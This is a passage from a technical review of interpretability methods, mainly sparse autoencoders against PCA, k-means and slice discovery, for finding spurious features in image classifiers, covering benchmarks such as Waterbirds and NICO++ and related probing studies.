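The methods produced very different numbers of candidates. DINOv3's vectors have 1,024 entries, so PCA could produce at most 1,024 directions, and the result in the table uses 256. The SAEs had 16,384 latents. A longer list is more likely to contain a good match, and Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE scores better as its dictionary grows. They subtract the untrained SAE's score before comparing dictionary sizes, but Beattie and colleagues report no such correction.

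The number of directions per class covered matters to an auditor with limited time. PCA covered 12 classes with 256 directions, or about one class per 21 directions. The standard SAE covered one per 410 latents, and the better SAE one per 188. This comparison is unfair to the SAEs in one respect, because many latents may represent real things that ADE20K doesn't label, such as textures or parts of objects. Still, a long list of latents helps only if the auditor has a good way to choose which ones to look at.

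The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, since k-means also had 16,384 candidates and did worst on coverage. But that many clusters may have hurt k-means. With 151 classes, there are more than 100 clusters per class. If 100 clusters divide up the sky evenly, each can contain only sky and still miss 99% of it. That would give high purity and very low average precision, as in the table. Goldberg and colleagues used only 1,000 clusters on CLIP, and their k-means beat their SAE at detection. Running k-means on DINOv3 with a few hundred clusters would help test this explanation.

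On purity, k-means beat the standard SAE by 0.795 to 0.748, although the paper's text lists purity among the measures on which SAEs did better. Purity matters for discovery because an auditor usually judges a candidate by its top images. By that standard, k-means did about as well as the best SAEs. Its clusters were easy to recognise, but few captured a whole class.

Beattie and colleagues also used labels from ADE20K's training images to choose among SAEs. They tried 24 combinations of learning rate and sparsity penalty for the standard SAE and kept the one whose latents best predicted the classes. They chose the network layer for the other methods in the same way. An auditor looking for an unnamed feature couldn't do this, so all the scores may be somewhat optimistic, and the SAEs had more settings to choose from.

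### From ordinary concepts to spurious features

People label "person" and "toilet" because they are easy to see and appear in many settings. A spurious feature can be just as visible, but it appears mostly with one class. ADE20K therefore doesn't test cases like the bird example, where two features match 95% of the time. Finding roads is necessary but not sufficient for finding roads that a classifier wrongly associates with cars.

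Another experiment by Beattie and colleagues is closer to an audit. *Heliconius* butterflies include pairs of species that have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists know a few small traits that separate them. The team fitted SAEs to 24,800 photographs of these butterflies and then ranked the latents by how well each one separated two lookalike subspecies. To do this, they took the latent's strongest activation in each photograph and computed

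$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs and $U$ is the Mann–Whitney statistic. The fraction is the same quantity as AUROC, so a latent that separates the subspecies perfectly scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

An expert on the team looked at the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs. For each pair, the top latent matched a known trait, as did 60–100% of the top five. One of the top images was of a butterfly labeled as the wrong species.

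An auditor could use the same ranking on waterbirds and landbirds. It needs only class labels, and it reduces 16,384 latents to a short list. The list would mix real traits with spurious ones, because both separate the classes, so a person would have to sort them. The ranking would also work on principal components or on similarity to cluster centres. Beattie and colleagues didn't try it on those, so the butterfly result supports the ranking more than it supports SAEs.

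### An earlier win for k-means

Klindt and colleagues (2023) found that k-means gave more interpretable directions than PCA, two other factorization methods or an SAE. Beattie and colleagues measured something different, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one.

They worked with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They took an early layer with 256 neurons and scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images looked:

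$$II(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k), \qquad M = 5$$

The similarity came from another network trained to recognise images. K-means averaged −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best SAE. The units are arbitrary, so the size of this gap is hard to judge. Varying the number of clusters from 128 to 512 made no difference.

The team checked the score against an earlier experiment in which people guessed which of two images would activate a neuron. Agreement was moderate on early layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, and weaker on later ones, so they used an early layer. Early layers mostly detect features such as colours and edges, which makes the result less relevant to objects such as bird feeders or rails. The SAE also followed a method from 2022, not the Matryoshka TopK design that did best on DINOv3.

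The score is higher when the top images look alike, much like purity in the DINOv3 study, and k-means did well on both. It doesn't measure whether a direction finds all the images that contain a given concept, which k-means did badly at. The two studies therefore agree more than their main findings suggest. K-means groups similar images well, but with many clusters it splits common concepts into pieces, although one clear piece may be enough for discovery.

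### Encoders trained with text

The last row of the DINOv3 table is discouraging for anyone who wants to audit CLIP with an SAE. On Perception Encoder, the same kind of SAE covered about 14 classes instead of 87, and its mAP was 0.110 instead of 0.389. That is only slightly better than PCA's score on DINOv3. Beattie and colleagues didn't run PCA, k-means or SemiNMF on Perception Encoder, so SAEs might still outperform them there. But the gap between the two encoders was nearly as large as the better SAE's lead over PCA on DINOv3, so evidence from one encoder may not apply to the other. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training on images alone produces vectors that are easier to split into sparse parts.

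Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared SAEs with SemiNMF, a simpler method, on 600,000 embeddings from the image-text encoders CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. At the same level of sparsity, every kind of SAE they tested reconstructed the embeddings better than SemiNMF, and a BatchTopK SAE did slightly better than the other SAEs.

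But lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean better concepts. In Beattie and colleagues' results, the SAE on Perception Encoder found few concepts even though it had the lowest error. On DINOv3, a Matryoshka SAE without TopK had a higher error (0.591) than k-means, but its coverage was 0.405, well above the standard SAE's 0.264. The Harvard comparison therefore shows that SAEs compress these embeddings well, but not that they would find more spurious features than SemiNMF.

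*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* includes a PCA baseline, but the task has little to do with discovery. The goal was to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet while preserving its accuracy on other kinds of images, such as sketches and artistic renditions. The SAE method penalised changes to the embeddings that an SAE couldn't express, as well as latents that became active for the first time. The PCA version penalised changes outside the top 16 principal directions. The paper also tested simple L1 and L2 penalties on the size of the change.

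| Penalty during fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| L1 | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| L2 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE | 82.9% | 64.6% |

PCA came within 0.1 points of the SAE on the other test sets, even though PCA used the same 16 directions for every image and the SAE could choose any 16 of its 2,048 latents for each one. The L2 penalty, which has no special directions, did just as well, so nearly all of the benefit seems to come from keeping the embeddings close to where they started. PCA's result therefore doesn't show that its directions are as good as the SAE's.

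The SAE's settings mattered much more than the choice between SAE and PCA. Accuracy on the artistic renditions fell from 78.5% to 72.0% when the number of active latents was doubled to 32, and from 78.5% to 76.0% when the dictionary was doubled to 4,096 latents. The team didn't retune the penalties for these versions, so retuning might recover some of the loss.

### Rare features and repeated runs

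PCA tends to rank rare features low, and SAEs have trouble with them too. Beattie and colleagues fitted an SAE to 56,300 photographs of fish and looked for ten body parts that people had labelled. The SAE found seven with an average precision of at least 0.3, and did better on parts that covered more patches. They suggest that finding rare structures may require more data, targeted sampling or new methods. This matters for auditing because a spurious feature may appear in only a small share of images.

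Papadimitriou and colleagues found a related problem when they trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points. They matched the latents from each pair of runs and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was only 0.16 across all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used, which accounted for about 99% of total activation.

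Common concepts therefore appear in every run, but an auditor who finds a rare feature in one SAE may not find it in the next. The auditor can still confirm that feature by testing the classifier directly. Failing to find a feature in one run is weak evidence that the encoder doesn't represent it. Training several SAEs would help, but it would multiply the number of latents to inspect. PCA gives the same directions every time, but in the bird example those are the merged ones.

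In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated why SAEs are inconsistent, using artificial data with known features. Each vector had 768 entries and combined about 60 features from a pool of 3,072 to 12,288. They measured how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE's score fell from 0.98 with the smallest pool to 0.18 with the largest, and a standard SAE's fell from 0.98 to 0.37. The match also got worse when a few features were common and most were rare, which is probably closer to real images.

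Across these tests, SAEs that agreed more between runs tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for their directions. If real encoders behave similarly, the 0.16 that Papadimitriou and colleagues measured is a reason to suspect that rarely used latents are accidents of training that correspond to nothing in particular.

Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the SAE's encoder, which estimates all the activations in a single step. Their alternative, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of SAE. This is promising for rare features, but the artificial features occurred independently of one another.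 A harder and more relevant test would make two of them appear together 95% of the time and check whether ConSDL could still separate them.

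## Clustering embeddings and errors

PCA, k-means and SAEs can all run on embeddings without a record of a classifier's errors, but slice discovery uses that record. A slice is a group of images that share some property, such as waterbirds on land, and slice discovery methods look for slices on which the classifier does badly. If a classifier recognizes waterbirds on water but misses many on land, it probably relies on the water.

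*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some collapsed-lung classifiers rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### How Domino groups mistakes

Domino embeds the images with an encoder such as CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space. It then fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions. Unlike k-means, this clustering method gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster. Images therefore tend to share a cluster if they look alike and the classifier makes the same mistake on them. Domino then describes each cluster with the text whose embedding fits it best.

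To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a known slice on which the model did badly because the slice was rare, had unreliable labels or broke a correlation in the training data. They used the slice labels only for scoring. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

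This is a proper test of discovery, and Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, which shows that the task is hard. The correlations in these cases ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, weaker than the correlation of about 0.9 in Waterbirds.

### What FACTS and ViG-Bias add

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) first train a new classifier to rely more on the spurious feature. They heavily penalise large weights, which pushes the classifier towards a simple rule, and "water means waterbird" is simpler than recognising the bird. They try several penalties and keep the one for which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class. A large variance suggests that the classifier is confidently right about most waterbirds on water and confidently wrong about most waterbirds on land.

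FACTS then fits a separate mixture to each class by maximizing

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(b_i \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of images in slice $j$, $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding of image $i$, and $b_i$ is the biased classifier's output for it. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the weight of that output relative to the embedding. A person then looks at the top images from the slices with the lowest accuracy.

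One reason for the extra training is that a large network can memorise rare images, and a search through its errors would then miss them. But FACTS examines a classifier built to take the shortcut, so it can show that the data encourage a shortcut, and the auditor still has to check whether the original classifier took it.

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) describes a refinement called ViG-Bias. It masks each image before embedding it, using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. The clusters should then depend more on the parts the classifier used.

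### When the test images contain no counterexamples

Suppose a classifier calls every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. If the test images only show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, it makes no mistakes, and Domino has no errors to group. FACTS can't help either, because its biased classifier would also be right about every image. Choi and Lim object to error-based methods in general because they need a test set containing images that break the correlation.

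Even a few counterexamples may not be enough for a method that groups errors to find a spurious feature. For *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) made a Waterbirds validation set with the same correlation between bird and background as the training data. Of its 3,696 images, 155 show landbirds on water and only 44 show waterbirds on land. An ordinary network classified 75% of those 44 correctly, which leaves 11 mistakes. Its accuracy on the other groups implies about 84 mistakes in total, more than half of them on birds with the usual background. The method therefore has to find a weak pattern in a small, noisy sample.

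The official Waterbirds validation set avoids this difficulty because its backgrounds aren't correlated with bird type. But only someone who already suspects the background would build such a set. Domino's problem statement assumes that training, validation and test images come from the same distribution, so counterexamples would be as rare in the test set as in the training set.

### How ConceptScope looks for bias without errors

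ConceptScope examines the training images instead of a classifier's mistakes. Choi and Lim trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on CLIP ViT-L/14 patch vectors from the ImageNet training set. They dropped latents that were never strongly active or were active on too many images, which left 3,103. GPT-4o named these from their top five images for about $7, but the later steps don't use the names.

The next step separates what defines a class from what accompanies it. Since each patch has its own activations, a latent $c$ marks out a region of the image. Choi and Lim blank out that region to get $x_{\setminus c}$, or blank out everything else to get $x_c$. If $s(x,y)$ is CLIP's similarity between an image and the class name $y$, the necessity and sufficiency of the latent are

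$$N = \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{s(x,y)}{s(x_{\setminus c},\,y)}, \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}_x \frac{s(x_c,\,y)}{s(x,y)}$$

A latent counts as a "target" concept if its average of $N$ and $S$ is high compared with that of the other latents for that class, and as "context" otherwise. Choi and Lim compute the scores on 128 images per class, and only for the 20 latents with the highest average activation.

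CLIP scored the similarity between a photograph of a freight car and its class name at 0.25. Blanking out the region for the "freight train" latent lowered the score to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27, so in this image the necessity is 1.25 and the sufficiency is 1.08. The railway tracks and the graffiti counted as context because blanking out either one made little difference and keeping only those regions lowered the score.

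ConceptScope labels a context concept a "bias" if its average activation over the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for that class's context concepts. It found, for example, that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and that necklaces often appear on mannequins. In the COCO dataset, it linked birds to bird feeders.

Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. If that holds for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an auditor would have about 2,450 concepts to review, which would take roughly three hours at the pace of the person who checked the PCA components for Neuhaus and colleagues. A list of that size is manageable, which answers a common complaint about large dictionaries. But Choi and Lim don't report how many of these concepts can cause a classifier to make mistakes, so their count can't be compared with the 322 spurious features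 that remained after checking in the PCA study.

### Where the sorting could go wrong

ConceptScope uses CLIP's similarity scores to determine what is necessary for a class. If CLIP relied heavily on feeders to recognise hummingbirds, blanking out the feeder could lower the similarity enough for ConceptScope to label the feeder a target concept, and the audit would not flag it as spurious.

Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's similarity to "albatross" was higher with the ocean (0.281 against 0.252), so the background did bias it. Yet the combined score for the ocean latent was only 0.83 on the ocean images, well below 1.05 for the seabird latent. They also repeated the sorting with two CLIP models trained on other data and got nearly the same categories. These results are reassuring about mild biases, but they are weaker evidence about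 strong ones, or about biases that all three models share because they learned from similar web photographs.

Small parts of the object may cause the opposite error. Blanking out a duck's feet hardly changes the picture, and the feet alone may not look much like a duck. Webbed feet could therefore be mislabeled as context, so a person still has to check the list.

The strength threshold compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, but a bias ought to be more common in one class than in others. Grass could pass the threshold for cows, horses and sheep, although it wouldn't help a classifier tell them apart. Dropping the latents that are active on too many images probably removes only the worst cases.

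A concept's frequency in the training images also doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. Choi and Lim divided test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, then measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and dropped when only the bias concept was weak. The drop is consistent with classifiers relying on the bias concepts, but photographs without the usual background may be harder for other reasons, such as odd angles or close-ups.

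### ConceptScope against the error-based methods

The comparison uses Precision@10. For each spurious attribute, a method returns the ten images it most strongly associates with the attribute, and the score is the share that contain it. NICO++ consists of photographs in six broad classes, such as mammals and birds. In the training data, each class appears mainly with one context, such as rocks or grass, and the number after "NICO++" gives the strength of this link as a percentage.

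| Dataset | Domino | FACTS | ViG-Bias | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NICO++ 75 | 24% | 55% | 60% | 72.9% |
| NICO++ 90 | 24% | 60.8% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| NICO++ 95 | 24% | 61% | 65% | 74% |

Three methods have perfect scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, so these datasets no longer separate the best methods. Two of the three don't use a sparse dictionary. Waterbirds is also easier than it looks, because the test images in each class are split evenly between the two kinds of background. Ten random images of waterbirds would score about 50%. On NICO++, where each class has six equally common contexts in the test set, random images would score about 17%. Domino's 24% is therefore close to chance, while ConceptScope's 74% is far above it.

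The SAE's share of the nine-point lead over ViG-Bias is harder to determine. All four methods use class labels and some version of CLIP's image encoder, so the comparison is reasonably fair in those respects. But Choi and Lim fitted their dictionary to 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, in which rocks and grass appear with many kinds of object, while FACTS fits its mixtures to a much smaller validation set. The bird example in the previous section suggests that such variety would help any method separate objects from backgrounds.

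The methods also have different aims. Domino, FACTS and ViG-Bias train a classifier and study its behaviour, whereas ConceptScope looks for concepts that are common in a class and then finds test images that contain them. Precision@10 measures whether a method finds the right images, which suits ConceptScope because it detects backgrounds directly. The metric does not count the other three methods' evidence that the background leads to mistakes.

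The obvious control would keep ConceptScope's pipeline and replace the SAE. K-means on the same patch vectors would also locate image regions and show how common each cluster is in a class, so the later steps could stay almost the same. PCA would work too, with a threshold on each component. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes this control. The appendix varies the thresholds and the CLIP model used for scoring, but always uses SAE latents. Goldberg and colleagues found that k-means clusters beat SAE latents at detecting named concepts in CLIP ViT-L/14, so k-means might well match the SAE here.

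### Named concepts in place of a dictionary

CB-SLICE takes its concepts from annotations. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 bird attributes and four backgrounds as concepts.

The method looks only at images that the model gets wrong. To find the concepts behind the mistakes, it switches each one off and on and measures how far the class prediction moves:

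$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, $\hat y$ is the original class prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two predictions. CB-SLICE keeps the ten concepts per class with the highest average $T_i$ and fits a mixture model to the predictions for those concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership in it.

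Konforti and colleagues compared it with Domino, k-means and three other methods. GEORGE clusters a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions where the model's loss is high. HiBug2 searches combinations of up to three annotated concepts for those on which the model's accuracy is below average. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. These are the Precision@10 scores on bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together.

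| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| K-means | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| GEORGE | 18% | 41% | 84% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Domino | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| CB-SLICE | 83% | 84% | 91% |

K-means does terribly here, but the test setup made that almost inevitable. Konforti and colleagues chose the number of clusters with a standard measure of how well separated they are, which gave four clusters on Waterbirds. They ran k-means on all the validation images, of which about 1% showed waterbirds on land. Four clusters can't be expected to isolate such a small group. CB-SLICE sorted only the misclassified images, into ten clusters, and more clusters give more chances of a good match. Running k-means on only the misclassified images, with ten clusters, would be a fairer comparison. GEORGE's good result on MetaShift, where about a sixth of the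 cats in the validation set are outdoors, suggests that fairly simple clustering can work when the unusual groups are larger.

Domino scored 90% on Waterbirds in the ConceptScope comparison but 62% here, and 53% on an ordinary network. The studies differ in several ways, but the shortage of counterexamples in this validation set probably explains much of the drop.

CB-SLICE also shows how an error slice can mislead an auditor into blaming the background alone. One of its clusters contained landbirds on water that the model called waterbirds. The water may have contributed to these mistakes, but it doesn't explain them by itself, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. The model also wrongly predicted that the birds in the cluster were "medium size", an attribute that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time.

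CB-SLICE depends on annotations that already include the background, so it can't find a feature nobody listed. An SAE seems unnecessary when good annotations exist, but its latents could perhaps serve as the concepts when they don't. Rao and colleagues used SAE latents this way to build classifiers, but Konforti and colleagues didn't try it with CB-SLICE. CB-SLICE also explains only bottleneck models, so someone auditing an ordinary classifier would have to train a second model and hope that it makes the same mistakes.

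### An audit from output probabilities alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns for an image, not embeddings. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class. Two language-model agents then revise the description according to whether the score is rising and how much further it has to rise. The system records the most successful descriptions and words so that they aren't lost while it tries others.

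For Waterbirds, the search began with "a picture of a bird". Another model listed the visible features of each high-scoring picture, and the most frequent included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used these descriptions to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same retraining with true group labels.

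This is a remarkable result for a method with so little access, but the word "water" is weaker evidence than it seems. An image generator asked for a duck will often draw it on a pond, so "water" could top the list even if the classifier did not use backgrounds. Running UNBOX on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would show whether "water" disappears, but the paper reports no such control. The ImageNet examples are more persuasive. Water, waves or marine animals, rather than the snorkel itself, often triggered a ResNet-50's "snorkel" class.

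UNBOX also has trouble with features that are hard to describe. It did poorly on howler monkeys, which Carnemolla and colleagues attribute to subtle textures in the foliage behind the animals. A dictionary could improve on UNBOX most in such cases, since an SAE or PCA could in principle give the texture its own direction. For a large, familiar feature like water, the auditor may need neither a dictionary nor access to the encoder.

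Each step of UNBOX's search takes about 15 seconds on two H100 GPUs, and the search allows up to 1,000 steps, or about four hours, per class. Many searches stop sooner, but auditing all 1,000 ImageNet classes could still take far longer than training an SAE. UNBOX also needs a classifier to query, so it can't audit a standalone encoder like DINO.

### Encoders that don't take the Waterbirds shortcut

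Waterbirds has a more basic problem than perfect scores. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use it to test whether SAEs can isolate a spurious correlation. They would train one probe on the biased data and another on balanced data, then remove the SAE directions linked to the background and retrain. The score was

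$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{after removal}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{balanced}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{biased}}}$$

They dropped the test because the three encoders they used, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, didn't seem to pick up the correlation, which leaves the metric's denominator close to zero. For example, if the probes score 95.0% and 95.4%, a change of 0.4 points after removal gives a perfect 1 or a very poor −1, depending on its direction.

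Dhimoila and colleagues mention this briefly, without figures or an explanation, so it is only a tentative warning. It also doesn't apply to every model. CLIP's worst-group accuracy with plain prompts was very low in the DIAL study, and Konforti and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 classified 96% of waterbirds correctly on water but 75% on land. Probes on newer encoders may do better because the bird is easier to detect from their embeddings.

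If so, a water latent in DINOv2 could achieve perfect Precision@10 even if no classifier built on that encoder relies on water. The benchmark would then test whether a method can find backgrounds rather than faults. Researchers could guard against this by first reporting how much worse the classifier does on the unusual combinations, then comparing methods only where that gap is large.

NICO++ currently looks like the better choice. It leaves room for improvement. Yenamandra and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's accuracy gap between usual and unusual contexts widened as the correlation grew stronger. Anyone using NICO++ with a newer encoder would need to measure that gap again.

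## Whether training the dictionary matters

Most serious doubts about SAEs come from research on language models. Simple methods have beaten SAEs at several tasks, SAEs with partly random weights have scored almost as well as fully trained ones, and two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. How much each finding matters for image audits depends on whether it concerns features that someone has already named and whether anyone has tested it on an image encoder.

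| Doubt | Named or unnamed features? | Checked on an image encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probes detect features better than SAE latents | Named | Yes, on CLIP, with the same result |
| Simple methods steer a model better | Named | Partly; results on removing features from CLIP are mixed |
| Partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones | Both | Only by eye, on CLIP |
| Training runs disagree about the dictionary | Mainly unnamed | Yes, with the same result |
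| SAEs miss rare features | Mainly unnamed | Partly, on parts of fish |
| SAEs don't help auditors explain a model's odd behaviour | Unnamed | No |

### Probing 113 text datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of SAEs against plain probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each text, they took an internal vector from the language model Gemma-2-9B and ran a ready-made SAE on it. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this with methods that used the original vector, including plain logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

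For each task, the team picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a few meaningful latents. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts were of a different type from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

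*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising SAE results repeatedly misled the team, then disappeared once they found a strong baseline. For example, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last word's vector. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the team gave the baseline its own way of combining information across words. Image researchers could make the same mistake by comparing an SAE on all of an image's patches with a probe on a single summary vector.

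Goldberg and colleagues avoided that mistake on CLIP, and their probes still beat the best SAE latents. So this doubt also applies to images, but only for features that someone can name and label.

### Finding a spurious feature with a plain probe

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for faults in their datasets, which is much closer to an audit. One task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it was mostly active on punctuation. The team then found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The SAE helped them discover this feature, which nobody had named in advance.

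They could have found it without the SAE, though. They ran the plain logistic regression for the same task over 2.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text and found that its score was highest on punctuation.

An auditor could do the same with images by training a probe to separate waterbirds from landbirds and ranking a large, varied collection of photographs by the probe's score. If empty lakes rank near the top, the auditor has found the shortcut without suspecting water beforehand. This method requires class labels but no dictionary. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked OpenImages in a similar way, although they used a PCA component and already suspected graffiti.

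A probe gives only one ranking, which is the weakness of this approach. If the classifier relies on lakes, boats and reeds, the lakes may fill the top of the list and hide the rest, whereas an SAE could give each its own latent. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this theoretical advantage. It is a reasonable argument for SAEs, but it also applies to PCA and k-means.

The SAE kept more of its advantage on another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not. A latent for ungrammatical text contradicted many of the labels and was often right. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their verdicts differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the latent classified them considerably better, probably partly because the SAE was trained without those labels and so couldn't learn their errors. Any unsupervised method would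 have that advantage, including the simpler ones.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training data didn't include.

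A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

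The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, partly because of their own experiment and partly because other groups had found similar results on probing, making models forget knowledge, and steering. The steering result came from Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025), in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs. All of these tasks start with a concept chosen by the researcher, which is the limitation that *Position* stresses.

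Smith and colleagues reported the best-known negative result for SAEs, but they were optimistic about using them to debug mysterious failures. Their own SAE probes quickly showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. This was a small success at finding spurious features that no one had named, though they think they could plausibly have found the brackets without an SAE, given more time. They removed these differences before running the comparison, which may have helped the plain probe, since it could otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

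Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't really test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts isn't necessarily more robust. His objection seems right about the sparse probes, but it doesn't account for the information lost in reconstruction. If an SAE drops a feature altogether, an auditor can't find it by browsing latents.

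Marks also disagrees with *Position* about what SAEs are good for. Marks is unsure whether they help discover spurious correlations, and values them more for removing a known one when no labelled data isolate it. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender when predicting people's professions from short biographies. They fixed it by switching off latents that a person judged to be about gender. Marks accepts that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

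That baseline is harder to apply to images, because removing a lake from a photograph takes a mask or an image generator, while removing "she" from a sentence only requires deleting the word. SAEs could therefore be more useful for removing spurious features in images than in text, though the mixed results for DIAL give only limited support for this.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on learning a dictionary at all. They trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while restricting what could be learned:

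- With a **frozen decoder**, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value. The SAE's encoder still learns when to activate it.
- With a **frozen encoder**, a random pattern determines how strongly each input activates a latent. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

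The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the vectors' variation that the SAE reconstructs. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses the one or five latents that best separate a labelled concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

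| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The team also measured how easy the latents were to describe. One language model wrote a description of each latent from its top texts, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

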